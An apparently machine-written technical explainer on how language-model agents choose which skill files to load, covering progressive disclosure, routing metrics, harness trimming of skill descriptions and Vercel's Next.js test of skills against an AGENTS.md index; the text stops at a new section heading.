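# How language-model agents choose which skills to load, and how those choices fail

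## What it means for a model to choose its own instructions

A large language model reads text and produces more text. A language-model agent is a program that uses such a model to work on a task over many steps, with tools for running commands, editing files or searching the web. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop."

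*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model answers without requesting another tool.

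The harness is the software around the model. It builds the prompt, runs the tools and records what happened. The system prompt comes near the top of the prompt and holds instructions that apply whatever the user asks. The user's request comes later, followed by a growing history of tool calls and their outputs.

### Skills and tools

A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference files, which an agent can load when needed. An agent's skill library is the set of skills available to it in a given run. Anthropic made its skill format an open standard in December 2025. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new hire. In its example, a skill for PDF files, the main file gives the general instructions, a separate file covers filling in forms, and a script extracts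 a document's form fields.

A tool is simpler than a skill. Codex's shell tool, for instance, has a name, a one-line description and a list of its arguments (the command, the working directory, a time limit). *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool as an atomic operation with a fixed interface and no decision-making inside it. A skill may contain instructions to call several tools in a particular order, but these have no effect until an agent acts on them.

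Skills differ from tools in two ways that matter for routing. The model sees a tool's whole interface before calling it, but sees only a skill's metadata (its name, a short description and the file's location) before opening it. Opening a skill also brings back instructions, while a tool call usually brings back a result. The harness appends the skill file to the prompt, where it stays for the rest of the run unless the harness compresses the history. The model's output at one step therefore determines which instructions it works under at the next, a choice that a person makes in advance in an ordinary prompt.

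Jiang and colleagues include the choice in their formal definition of a skill, which has four parts: an applicability condition, a policy for acting, a termination condition and a callable interface. The applicability condition is a function that takes the agent's current observations and goal and returns yes or no. When a skill is stored as a text file, usually no code computes this function. Instead, the model reads a sentence like "Use when working with PDF files" and decides whether to open the file.

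### Why agents load instructions on demand

The alternative, putting every skill into the prompt in full, would work for three skills, but a large library can exceed the context window, the maximum number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) that a model can handle in one call, input and output together. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured about 767,000 public skills and found that the median main file was roughly 1,200 tokens long. Five hundred skills of that size would take up 600,000 tokens, not counting the user's request. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation page, the metadata takes about 100 tokens per skill, so loading only the metadata for the same library would take about 50,000.

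Hence progressive disclosure: the harness shows the model only metadata at first, and the full instructions only when the model opens the skill.

Money is another reason, because the harness resends the whole prompt on every pass through the loop. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper, but not free. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured this cost for context files, which are instructions about a code repository that the harness always loads. The paper tested four models, each in its own maker's harness: Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.1 Mini and GPT-5.2 in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. The files raised the average cost of a task by over 20%.

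Skill metadata also takes up context, so Anthropic's claim that users can install many skills "without context penalty" holds for a small library but not for a very large one. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, counted input tokens per run for three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. The average was about 485,000 tokens, and adding ten skills made no visible difference. Adding a hundred raised it to 619,000, and adding a thousand raised it to 1.95 million.

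Irrelevant skills can also distract a model. As a prompt grows, models recall its contents less accurately, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot. Adding instructions can also make a model less likely to follow each one. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews two tests of this. In IFScale, a 2025 test, the best of 20 models followed only 68% of 500 simultaneous instructions. In a 2026 experiment, five models produced almost no answers free of violations once there were 80 rules. Newer models may well do better, and the comparison is loose because all of those rules applied at once, while most skills in a library don't apply to a given task. Still, these results are a reason to keep the full text of irrelevant skills out of the prompt.

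Progressive disclosure requires the model to choose skills on little evidence. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the text of the open standard, a description can run to 1,024 characters and should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. The standard's example of a poor description is "Helps with PDFs." The description's writer doesn't know what task will come along, and the model can compare the description with the skill's instructions only by opening the file, which is the extra reading that progressive disclosure is meant to avoid.

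Skill routing means deciding which skills, if any, to load for a task. In implicit routing, the agent decides while it works, between reading files and writing code. In preselection, a separate step picks a few skills before the agent starts. Products such as Claude Code and Codex differ in how they present the list of skills and open the skill files, but in implicit routing the model's own output starts the loading.

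### Four records of one choice

Suppose a user wants a sales report as a PDF, and the library contains a suitable skill. An observer could ask four questions about the agent's choice, each requiring different evidence.

- **What it states.** The model writes that it will use the PDF skill. This is a self-reported choice, and so is a claim afterwards to have used it.
- **What it opens.** The harness's log shows that the agent read the skill file, or that it didn't.
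- **What it follows.** The agent's later actions match the file's instructions, or depart from them.
- **Whether the result improves.** The report comes out better than it would have without the skill.

Success on any line guarantees nothing about the next. A model can name a skill and never open it: in one of Liu and colleagues' runs, GLM-5 planned to load three skills and opened one. (The reverse happens too, as agents sometimes load skills that were absent from their plan.)

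Opening the file doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. In *OpenSkillEval* (2026), telling agents to use the skill raised the share of runs in which they read the file from about 48% to 94%, averaged over a group that included Claude Opus 4.6. Agents still acted on their own judgment after reading, so the study sorts a skill's steps into those that agents followed, skipped or contradicted. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise scores opening and following separately, because a model that recognises the right skill often departs from its procedure.

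Following a skill is also the hardest of the four to measure. *Skill Following* (2026) uses a rough proxy, checking whether a retrieved skill's identifier, or a code pattern from it, appears in the submitted answer. This could miss a procedure that leaves no trace in the answer, and it could give credit to an answer that only mentions the skill's name. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) breaks the skill into weighted steps and gives credit for a step only if the log contains evidence of it, so an agent gets no credit for merely saying it ran the final check. This method takes more work and depends on someone having listed the right steps.

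An agent may follow its instructions faithfully without completing more tasks. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, the harness loaded context files automatically, so routing played no part in the results. The coding agents followed the instructions well and did more exploration and testing. Yet files written by a language model barely changed success rates, and files written by the repositories' developers raised them by 2.4%, a difference too small to tell from chance on 138 tasks.

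The result needs to be compared with the same agent's result on the same task without the skill. A pass alone shows little, because an agent can succeed by trial and error while loading irrelevant skills and skipping required steps, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

### Names for the errors

A missed skill is a relevant skill that the agent did not load. A spurious skill is one that the agent loaded although the task did not need it. When the agent loads a spurious skill in place of the one it needed, the combined error is usually called a *wrong skill*. For example, the agent might load a general spreadsheet skill when the task required the company's own accounting procedure.

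Models can load a skill even when none of the available skills is relevant. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) tested models on short lists of retrieved skills, some of which contained no relevant skill. For most models, having a relevant skill on the list made little difference to whether they loaded any skill.

Unchecked compliance happens after loading, when the agent follows a skill's instructions without testing whether they are correct or suit the task. For example, a payroll skill might contain last year's tax rate, and the agent might apply it to this year's wages even though the new rate is in another open file. The agent loaded the right skill and would score very well on following instructions, which is a good reason not to treat following as the goal.

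### Recall, precision and the zero-load rate

Liu and colleagues define loaded-skill recall as the share of the relevant skills that the agent opened. If G is the set of relevant skills and L is the set that the agent opened, recall is |G ∩ L| / |G|. Precision is the share of the opened skills that are relevant, or |G ∩ L| / |L|.

Take an invented task that needs skills A and B. The agent opens A and C. It found one of the two skills it needed, so recall is one half. One of the two skills it opened was relevant, so precision is one half as well. B is a missed skill and C a spurious one. (Whether C is a *wrong* skill, opened to do B's job, the numbers can't tell.) Other behaviour on the same task gives other scores:

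| Skills opened | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A only | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| A, B, C, D and E | 1 | 2/5 | 4/7 |
| none | 0 | undefined | 0 |

If recall were the only measure, an agent could get a perfect score by opening every skill. Zhu and colleagues score selection with F1, which combines recall and precision. It is twice the number of needed skills the agent opened, divided by the total number it opened plus the number needed. If a task needs no skills, recall is undefined, and their score is 1 if the agent opens nothing and 0 otherwise.

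The zero-load rate is the share of runs in which the agent opened no skill. Agents with the same average recall can have different zero-load rates. Suppose two agents each attempt the invented task, which needs skills A and B, ten times. The first opens both skills in five runs and neither in the other five, while the second opens only A in all ten. Both have an average recall of 50%, but the zero-load rate is 50% for the first and zero for the second, so they probably need different fixes.

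All of this depends on a log that records every way of opening a file. Liu and colleagues count both calls to a dedicated loading tool and direct reads of the skill file, since an agent with file-system access can use either. For preselection, they compute the same recall fraction over the skills the selector picked and call it selected-skill recall. A selector can score well on this measure even if the agent opens none of the selected skills.

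### SkillsBench

Several of the experiments on routing rely on SkillsBench to determine which skills are relevant. This benchmark, by Li and colleagues, has 87 tasks in eight domains, from natural science to office work. Each task comes with one or more skills chosen by experts and with automatic pass-or-fail tests. The skills contain expertise for a class of problems rather than the answer to one, and the task's instructions never name them. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, access to the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Pass rates also varied by harness. With skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of the time in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the tasks, in some cases because they prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or displaced a better approach that the agent would have taken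 without them.

A skill counts as "relevant" here if it came with the task, even if the agent doesn't need it. An agent that already knows the procedure and doesn't open the file scores a miss, although it may have lost nothing. To address this, Zhu and colleagues kept a task only if five strong agents averaged at most 30% success without the skill and gained at least 40 points with it, and if the successful runs covered most of the skill's key steps. Success on the resulting test tasks rose from 16.8% without the skill to 67.6% with it, so a miss there is likely to hurt performance. A miss on the full SkillsBench set is weaker evidence of harm.

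The benchmark alone is also an easy test of routing, since each task supplies only the skills that belong to it. Li and colleagues found that discovering those skills was usually not the bottleneck. To make routing harder, experimenters mix irrelevant skills, called distractors, into the library and leave the task, its files and its tests unchanged.

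## Claude Code, Codex and JSON selectors: how the choice is set up

Claude Code and Codex present a skill library to the model in slightly different ways, and the differences can determine whether a skill's description reaches the model. Both follow the design Anthropic introduced for Claude in 2025, which extends progressive disclosure to a third level, where the model opens further files only if the main skill file refers to them.

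The design spread within days of becoming an open standard on 18 December 2025. On 19 December, Willison (2025) noted that the standard's homepage listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among its adopters, but not OpenAI. A day later, he wrote that OpenAI had added skills to the Codex documentation.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "Write the notice to customers about Tuesday's upgrade", and a folder called `release-notes` on the user's machine contains this invented SKILL.md file:

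```
---
name: release-notes
description: Drafts release notes from merged pull requests. Use when the user asks for release notes, a changelog or the notice that customers get before an upgrade.
---

1. Run scripts/list_merged.py to list the changes.
2. Group them by the part of the product they affect.
3. If a change breaks customers' existing code, read breaking-changes.md.
```

The lines between the dashes are the header, which holds the metadata.

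When a session starts, the harness looks for skill folders. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, Claude Code searches the user's home folder, the project folder and the folders above it up to the root of the repository. It also adds skills from plugins, an employer's central settings and the user's claude.ai account. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills* page, Codex searches similar places and comes with a few skills of its own.

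Part of the choice is fixed during the scan, before the model is involved. If the user and the project each have a skill called `release-notes`, typing the name in Claude Code runs the user's copy, while Codex keeps both. Claude Code also ignores skills in folders below the starting folder until the model reads or edits a file there. A needed skill can therefore be missing from the list when the model plans its work and appear only partway through.

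The harness then writes an entry for each skill into the prompt. In Codex, the entry for the example would look roughly like this (the exact punctuation is made up):

```
- release-notes: Drafts release notes from merged pull requests. Use when the user asks for release notes, a changelog or the notice that customers get before an upgrade. (file: /home/ana/.agents/skills/release-notes/SKILL.md)
```

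The model then decides which skills to load. Claude Code partly restricts this choice with the `paths` setting, which allows automatic loading only when the model is working on files whose names match a pattern.

The prompt in Liu and colleagues' own harness requires the agent to check for a matching skill before it runs any commands, and to use skills instead of writing its own solutions. Even so, their agents often loaded no skills when the library was large.

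In Claude Code, the model loads a skill by calling a dedicated Skill tool, and the harness adds the skill's text to the conversation as a single message. In Anthropic's original example, the model read the skill's file with an ordinary shell command. In Liu and colleagues' harness, the agent can either print the file from its listed location or reply with only a small JSON object that names the skill. The agent can't send any commands in the same turn as the JSON object, so loading a skill this way takes up a step.

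The skill text that the model sees may differ from the file on disk. A Claude Code skill can contain a shell command, such as one that lists uncommitted changes, and the harness normally runs the command and puts its output in the text before the model sees it. If the command fails, the skill fails to load. The log would then record the model's request for a skill whose instructions it never received.

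Once the text of `release-notes` is in its prompt, the model has to choose whether to open the skill's other files. If Tuesday's upgrade breaks customers' code, the model should open `breaking-changes.md`, but nothing forces it to, so a log entry for SKILL.md doesn't prove that the agent read all the instructions it needed. The agent can run a script without reading it, in which case only the output takes up space in the prompt. OpenAI describes the same order in a post about its own code repositories, with reference files and scripts coming last.

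A loaded skill does not always stay in the prompt. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces the history with a summary and then reattaches the skills that the session has used, starting with the most recent. It keeps only the first 5,000 tokens of each skill and 25,000 tokens in total. Five long skills reach that limit, so the text of a sixth, loaded earlier, is dropped, even though the log correctly shows that the agent opened it.

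### Settings that move the choice

A user can skip routing by naming the skill. In Claude Code, typing `/release-notes` at the start of a message makes the harness load the skill without any decision by the model. In Codex, the user types a dollar sign and the skill's name. If the name appears later in a Claude Code message, as in "go ahead and /release-notes for Tuesday", the model is only permitted to run the skill, and it judges from the wording whether the user wants that.

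A skill's author can also allow only users to invoke it. In Claude Code, the header line `disable-model-invocation: true` removes the skill's description from the prompt and stops the model from loading the skill on its own. Anthropic recommends this for skills with side effects, such as deploying software: "You don't want Claude deciding to deploy because your code looks ready." If the model tries to load the skill anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and tells the model not to carry out the same steps another way. The equivalent setting in Codex is `allow_implicit_invocation: false`, which goes in a separate file in the skill's folder.

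Claude Code also has the opposite setting, `user-invocable: false`, which lets only the model load a skill. This suits background knowledge, such as an account of how an old system works.

Because of these settings, a log of skill loads doesn't always show how well the model chooses skills. If a user typed the skill's name, the load isn't evidence that the model can choose the right one. A missing load also isn't evidence of a poor choice when only users can load the skill, so a fair count of missed skills would include only those that were visible to the model and that it was allowed to load.

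### How trimming hides a skill

Both makers limit how much of the prompt the skill list may take up. Claude Code's rules have changed a good deal in a year:

| Harness | Limit on the list | What the harness cuts | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.0.70, December 2025 | 15,000 characters | Whole entries | None |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 1% of the context window, and 1,536 characters of description per skill | Descriptions of the least-used skills; every name stays | In the debug log |
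| Codex, 2026 | About 2% of the context window, or 8,000 characters if the window's size is unknown | Parts of descriptions, then whole entries | Shown to the user |

The figures for Codex come from OpenAI's documentation. *The Router Within* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also gives the 2% cap. The router in that paper selects skills from the model's internal states instead of the list.

At Anthropic's estimate of about 100 tokens per skill, 1% of a 200,000-token window holds about 20 full entries, and 2% holds about 40. In a million-token window, the same percentages hold about 100 and 200, so a library of 500 skills doesn't fit in full under either limit.

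The effective limit may be lower still. At about four characters per token, 1% of a million-token window is about 40,000 characters. But *Cutting 160 Claude Code skill descriptions to 130 characters* (rulestack, November 2026) reported that the list stopped at 30,000 characters with Opus 5.5, which has a window of that size. Shortening the descriptions of 160 skills to 130 characters each made them all fit in Claude Code version 2.1.319, but version 2.1.322 left one out. A software update can apparently change which skills are listed for the model, even if the skill library stays the same.

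Vaughan (2026), in *The 2% Ceiling*, quotes a Codex warning that the harness had shortened descriptions "by an average of 109 characters per skill." The description of `release-notes` is 153 characters long. Without its last 109, the model would see:

```
- release-notes: Drafts release notes from merged pull reques
```

The user asked for a notice to customers, but the harness had removed the words that connected this request to the skill. A good model might still connect the request to release notes, or it might write the notice without opening the skill. In the second case, the log would record a missed skill without showing that the harness had removed those words. Both makers advise authors to put the main use at the start of the description, which helps with that use but not with the second or third.

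Claude Code now keeps every skill's name but can drop its description entirely. In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, Crosley had 84 skills installed and found by accident that Claude Code gave the model only the names of five, including `swiftui`, `testing-philosophy` and `typeset`. Crosley concluded that these skills could never load automatically, which seems too strong, because a model working on an app built with SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for user interfaces, could well open `swiftui` from its name alone. The name `typeset` is a much weaker clue. Crosley saw no error or warning, which fits with Claude Code writing its warning to a debug log that users see only if they turn it on.

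The older behaviour was worse. According to *claude code skills not triggering* (2025), Claude Code left surplus skills off the list altogether. Its system prompt also included an instruction never to use an unlisted skill, so an agent that obeyed it would have missed all the surplus skills.

Dropping the least-used descriptions first makes sense if past use predicts future use, but it works poorly for skills meant for rare jobs. A procedure for restoring a lost database might go unused for a year and lose its description, making the model less likely to open it when it is needed. Each time the model fails to load the skill, it also stays near the bottom of the ranking. Users can get around this by raising the limit, or by listing less important skills by name only to free space for other descriptions.

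Cursor, another coding agent, also trims skill descriptions. In a thread on its forum titled *Skill descriptions are truncated in initial agent context*, a user reported that descriptions stopped at 80 characters in the cloud version and were missing entirely in the local one. Cursor replied that this was intentional, to stop a large skill list from crowding out the user's code and conversation. Its agent shortens the descriptions first and, if they still don't fit, lists only the files' paths.

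When an agent in one of these products misses a skill, it's worth checking the skill list before blaming the model. Claude Code's `/context` command reports the list's size after trimming. Before version 2.1.196, it counted every description in full and could report several times the real size. Experiments need the same check. Liu and colleagues' harness puts the full metadata of every skill in the prompt, even with a thousand distractors, so their results apply to models that see a complete list. At their default limits, Claude Code and Codex would have cut most of a list that long.

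### A separate selector that returns JSON

The idea behind preselection is older than skills. In 2023, LangChain, an open-source framework for building language-model applications, offered a router that gave a model the names and descriptions of several prompts. The model replied with a JSON object naming the prompt that best suited the user's input, or "DEFAULT" if none did, and the program sent the input to that prompt.

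Liu and colleagues print a similar selection prompt in their appendix. In it, the model acts as a skill-routing assistant and picks the available skills most likely to be useful for a task. It must return only a JSON array of skill names, with no explanation or surrounding formatting, or an empty array if no skill is relevant. The prompt also sets a maximum number of names, which was five in their experiments. The list of skills follows these instructions, and the task description comes last.

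For the request about Tuesday's upgrade, a good answer would be:

```
["release-notes"]
```

Ordinary code then matches the returned names to the installed skills and builds the agent's prompt with only those skills' metadata. The agent works as it would in implicit routing, except that its list has at most five entries. Liu and colleagues found that this recovered much of the recall that agents lost in large libraries.

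The selector has less information than the agent because it gets only the task description and the metadata, and doesn't open any files. If the list of changes for Tuesday's upgrade is a scanned PDF, the selector can't detect that the agent will need a PDF skill, and by the time the agent opens the file, the skill is no longer on its list. The cap of five also limits recall, which couldn't exceed 5/6 on a task that needed six skills.

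### What a schema can guarantee

A prompt that asks for a JSON array can still get back a paragraph of prose, or the name of a skill that doesn't exist. Structured output is meant to prevent this. The developer attaches a schema, a formal description of the permitted answers, to the request. With strict enforcement, the software that generates the model's output excludes, at every step, any token that would break the schema. For an invented library of three skills, the schema might be:

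```
{
  "type": "array",
  "items": {"enum": ["release-notes", "pdf", "brand-voice"]},
  "maxItems": 5
}
```

The word `enum` introduces a fixed list of allowed values. Unless the output breaks off early or the model refuses to answer, the program will be able to parse the reply, and every name in it will belong to an installed skill. Without the fixed list, the schema would guarantee only an array of strings, which might not be real skill names. Liu and colleagues' matching step catches invented names after the model replies, since they match no installed skill.

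An answer can satisfy the schema and still name the wrong skill. If the task is to write a notice to customers, `["pdf"]` is as valid as `["release-notes"]` but would not help. A selector that picks skill names at random would score 100% on a test that only checks whether answers are valid.

A valid and correct choice may also go unused. LangChain's router sent the user's input straight to the prompt that the model named, but in Liu and colleagues' design the agent still has to open the selected skill's file. A developer could remove that step by having the harness paste the full text of every selected skill into the prompt, though the agent would then also receive the instructions of any skill that the selector picked by mistake.

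Allowing the selector to return an empty array matters because many requests need no skill, and a selector that must name one will pick an unneeded skill for each of them. A strict schema that requires at least one name from the list forces a choice even when the model would have written "none of these fit" in free text.

Always returning a fixed number of names causes a milder version of the same problem. Liu and colleagues also tested a selector that ranks skills by how similar their text is to the task and returns the top five. Their tasks have 2.52 relevant skills on average, so the selector's precision on a large library can't average much above 50%, however well it ranks the skills.

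The experiments can't show how well a model uses the empty answer, `[]`, because every SkillsBench task comes with at least one relevant skill. A selector that was far too reluctant to return `[]` would not have scored any worse. Under preselection, if the selector wrongly returns `[]` for the notice to customers, the agent starts work with no skills on its list and can't revisit the choice.

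## Vercel's Next.js test: a relevant skill left unopened

Agents can fail to open a relevant skill even when it is the only one in the library. In January 2026 Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested a coding agent with a single skill that contained the framework's documentation. According to Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, the agent did not open the skill in 56% of cases.

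Next.js 16 introduced features too recent to appear in the models' training data. For example, code that intercepts requests now belongs in a file named `proxy.ts` instead of `middleware.ts`. Without this information, a model writes code for the old version.

Vercel supplied the documentation in two ways, through the skill and through an index in AGENTS.md. Many harnesses load AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions, at the start of every session (Claude Code's equivalent is CLAUDE.md). The 8-kilobyte index listed only the documentation's folders and the files in each, so the agent still had to open the files it needed.

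Vercel checked whether the agent's code built, whether it passed a linter (a program that looks for common mistakes) and whether it passed the task's tests:

| Condition | Build | Lint | Tests | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Skill available | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill, plus an instruction to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index always in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

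In the third condition, AGENTS.md included an instruction to explore the project and then invoke the skill, and the agent opened the skill in more than 95% of cases.

The skill made no difference by default, which is a little odd because the agent opened it 44% of the time. If opening it in 95% of cases added 26 points, opening it in 44% should have added about 12. Perhaps the agent mostly opened it on tasks it would have passed anyway. The sample may also have been too small to show the gain.

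### What the sample can support

The post doesn't name the model or harness, or give the number of tasks. The code change that released the index, Next.js' *feat(next-codemod): add agents-md command for AI coding agents*, lists 19 tasks, and the agent passed all of them with the index. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of tasks out of 19, so the other conditions probably used the same set. The overall scores would then be 10, 10, 15 and 19 tasks passed.

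Vercel suggested that an unused skill might distract the agent, because the share of tasks passing their tests fell from 63% to 58%, a difference of one task.

The agent did better on nine tasks with the index than with no documentation, and worse on none. If each task on which the two conditions differed had been equally likely to favor either one, a result that lopsided would happen about once in 256 tries. The index led the skill with an instruction by only four tasks, which would happen by chance about one time in eight. So the test gives good evidence that the index helped, but much weaker evidence that it beat a skill that the agent actually opened.

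The 56% figure doesn't match a whole number out of 19. It may come from repeated runs, or from an earlier version of the test suite, since Vercel reports the figure before describing how it removed ambiguous tasks and covered more of the new features.

About ten of the 19 tasks appear from their names to cover older Next.js practice, such as using the framework's own link and image components. The agent passed ten tasks without documentation. Vercel doesn't say which ten, but if they were the older ones, not opening the skill on those tasks didn't lower the agent's score.

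The published numbers are also inconsistent. In a Hacker News thread on the post (maximedupre, 2026), one commenter read the screenshots as showing 29, 31, 32 and 33 passes out of 33. A baseline of 29 out of 33 is 88%, far above the 53% in the tables. The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents* describes a results image with a column labelled "Claude.md", which suggests the harness was Claude Code.

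### How the wording changed the result

Vercel tried more than one instruction for getting the agent to use the skill. With the same skill and documentation, telling the agent "You MUST invoke the skill" produced worse results than telling it to explore the project first and then invoke the skill.

The post's example is a task about `'use cache'`, a line that a developer adds to code so that Next.js stores the result and reuses it. In version 16, the line works only if the developer also turns on a setting in the project's configuration file, `next.config.ts`. When told to invoke the skill first, the agent wrote the page correctly but missed the configuration change. When it explored the project first, it made both changes.

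Vercel's explanation is that an agent that reads the documentation first "anchors on doc patterns" and misses the project's own context. This is plausible, because an agent that has already looked around the project knows that a configuration file exists and can read the documentation with that in mind. But Vercel describes only this one task and doesn't give separate pass rates for the two wordings, so the size of the effect is unknown. In a later article, Vercel pointed out that a simple automatic check for changes to `next.config.ts` would have caught the mistake.

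Small changes in wording matter in other products too. A commenter in maximedupre's thread tried to get Google's Antigravity, another coding agent, to follow an AGENTS.md file. "Follow the instructions in AGENTS.md" failed in all three attempts, while "I will follow the instructions in AGENTS.md" worked in all three. Three attempts per wording is very little evidence, and a different model could easily reverse the result.

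*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned larger experiment, with 20,400 trials using Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each in four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi). One part will vary how strongly the instructions tell the agent to use skills, both with and without the relevant skill in the library. The one skill in Vercel's test covered the framework used in every task, so the test couldn't show whether a forceful instruction also makes agents load skills they don't need.

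Lee and colleagues also calculate that an experimenter needs about 59 trials without a miss to be 95% confident that a skill loads more than 95% of the time.

### Vercel's three explanations

Vercel offers three reasons for the index's success: the agent does not have to decide whether to look something up, the information is available on every turn, and the agent does not have to choose between reading the documentation first and exploring the project first.

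The first reason is only partly right. The index lists files, and the agent still has to decide to open one. Vercel had placed an instruction above the list, telling the agent to prefer "retrieval-led reasoning" to what it remembered from training. A follow-up change to the code, Next.js' *Improve agents-md prompt to force doc retrieval*, reports that agents would ignore this instruction. In a new test, the user asked only "Log every request to the console", which in Next.js 16 requires the new `proxy.ts` file. The pass rate depended on the instruction:

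| Instruction in the always-loaded file | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Prefer retrieval-led reasoning | 0% |
| CRITICAL: MUST read docs | about 20–40% |
| What you remember is WRONG | 100% (6 of 6) |

Always-present text can therefore fail in much the same way as a skill. The agent sees that documentation exists and doesn't open it. (By Lee and colleagues' method of calculation, six passes out of six establish only that the true rate is above about 61%.)

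The index and a skill's metadata are both in the prompt on every turn, so constant availability doesn't clearly separate the two methods either. But the index is more detailed. A skill's description might say that it covers Next.js, while the index names individual topics, so an agent that sees a file about caching has a more specific reason to open it.

The later instructions don't fit well with Vercel's advice to explore first. The wording that passed six out of six required the agent to search and read the documentation "before any task", which is close to the order that did badly in the `'use cache'` case. Exploring first may suit tasks that touch several existing files, but it doesn't seem to be a general rule.

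In the third condition, the agent opened the skill in nearly every case and still failed about four of the 19 tasks, so failure to open the skill can't account for the whole gap between 53% and 100%.

### Different content, or a different way of loading it?

Several developers in the thread objected that Vercel had compared two different texts. One asked what would have happened if the skill had contained the same compressed index. Vercel didn't test this, but a later experiment kept the text the same.

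*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied real skills to which a maintainer had added a rule, such as a command to run. It measured how much more often agents took the action the rule required with the new version of the skill than with the old. In one setting the skill's full text was already in the prompt, and in the other the agent had to decide whether to read it. The agents ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple open-source harness.

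When the agent decided what to load, it kept about 51% of the gain on average across four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost nothing, gaining 19 percentage points either way, though it had only one run per condition. The other three, all open-weight models, kept about 38%. On-demand loading thus reduces the gain independently of any difference in content, by an amount that depends heavily on the model.

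A missed skill doesn't always make the result worse. *mimeo* (2026) turned the public writings of well-known experts into skills and tested them on tasks such as code review. When the skills were installed in Claude Code's skill folder for on-demand use, the agent loaded one in only 5 of 16 runs. Its answers still scored 0.979 for coverage, against 0.957 when the skill text was always present. A competent model can review code without reading about an expert's research interests. Vercel, however, chose its tasks to include functions newer than the model's training data, which the model couldn't recall, so a missed skill did unusual harm.

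### The price of always-present instructions

An index for one framework is small enough to include in every prompt, since 8 kilobytes is about 2,000 tokens. Fifty such indexes would add 100,000 tokens to every prompt, while the metadata for fifty skills would add about 5,000. Vercel's test covered only one framework, so it did not measure this problem. Skills also have a scaling problem, since agents open fewer of them when the library is very large.

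Anthropic advises Claude Code users to put only broadly applicable instructions in CLAUDE.md and the rest in skills. It warns that the model ignores instructions when the file is too long. Text that is always loaded can also conflict with other instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company found requests in its own use of Claude Code that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments".

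Neither method is always cheaper. *Skill Blocks* (2026) compared several ways of loading the same skill text and found that selective loading did best with large skills used over many turns. Its advantage nearly disappeared for a small skill that every task needed.

Claude Code has an intermediate option, a rule tied to a file pattern. According to *Cortex* (2026), the harness adds the rule to the prompt when the agent reads a matching file, so the model doesn't have to choose it. A Next.js team could attach the caching instructions to `next.config.ts`, but an agent that never opened that file would not receive them. That may be what happened in the `'use cache'` case, where the agent may never have opened the file.

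The Next.js team now uses both AGENTS.md and skills, but for different purposes. In March, it began including an AGENTS.md file in new projects (Next.js, 2026). This file replaces the index with a short instruction to read the documentation. In version 16.3, the team retired its skills for general framework knowledge and kept those for multi-step jobs, such as migrating an app to a new feature. Its sample prompts for these jobs name the skill, so the agent doesn't have to choose one.

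### Wix's 250 evaluations

Wix, which makes website-building software, also compared skills with documentation, but its results provide little evidence about whether agents open skills. Wix's *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* covers building extensions with Wix's command-line tools and writing scripts for its programming interfaces. Some agents could fetch documentation that Wix had improved after studying earlier failures. Others had only skills, or Wix's own tools with skills included.

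On the extension tasks, agents with documentation completed 85% and agents with skills completed 78%. On the scripting tasks, both groups completed 80%. Wix had each agent judge whether its own work was complete, and it doesn't report how often the agents opened a skill.

Wix attributes the lower score to mistakes in the skills. One skill told agents to build a widget with a popular React-based library, but the project template was set up for Wix's own solution. The agent built the widget as the skill instructed, ran into the mismatch and started again, using 94% more tokens than the runs with documentation. Accurate skills reduced token use by 30–50%.

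### Newer models

Vercel's result describes models from early 2026. The current Next.js results page includes newer models. It uses a later version of the suite and counts a task as passed if any of four attempts succeeds. In April, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code passed 36% of tasks without AGENTS.md and 64% with it. These older scores are probably too low, because the page counts tasks added since then as failures. By autumn, GPT-6.1 Terra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed every task without the file. The file still helped some other models, raising Claude Sonnet 5's score from 82% to 100% and Kimi K3's, in OpenCode, from 86% to 100%.

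The page includes no test condition with a skill, so these scores don't show whether the newer models would open the skill that Vercel's agent ignored. In other tests, some later models open a relevant skill more than 90% of the time. On the Next.js tasks, the strongest models would now lose little by not opening the skill.

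## Libraries of 5 to 200 skills: when similar descriptions are confused

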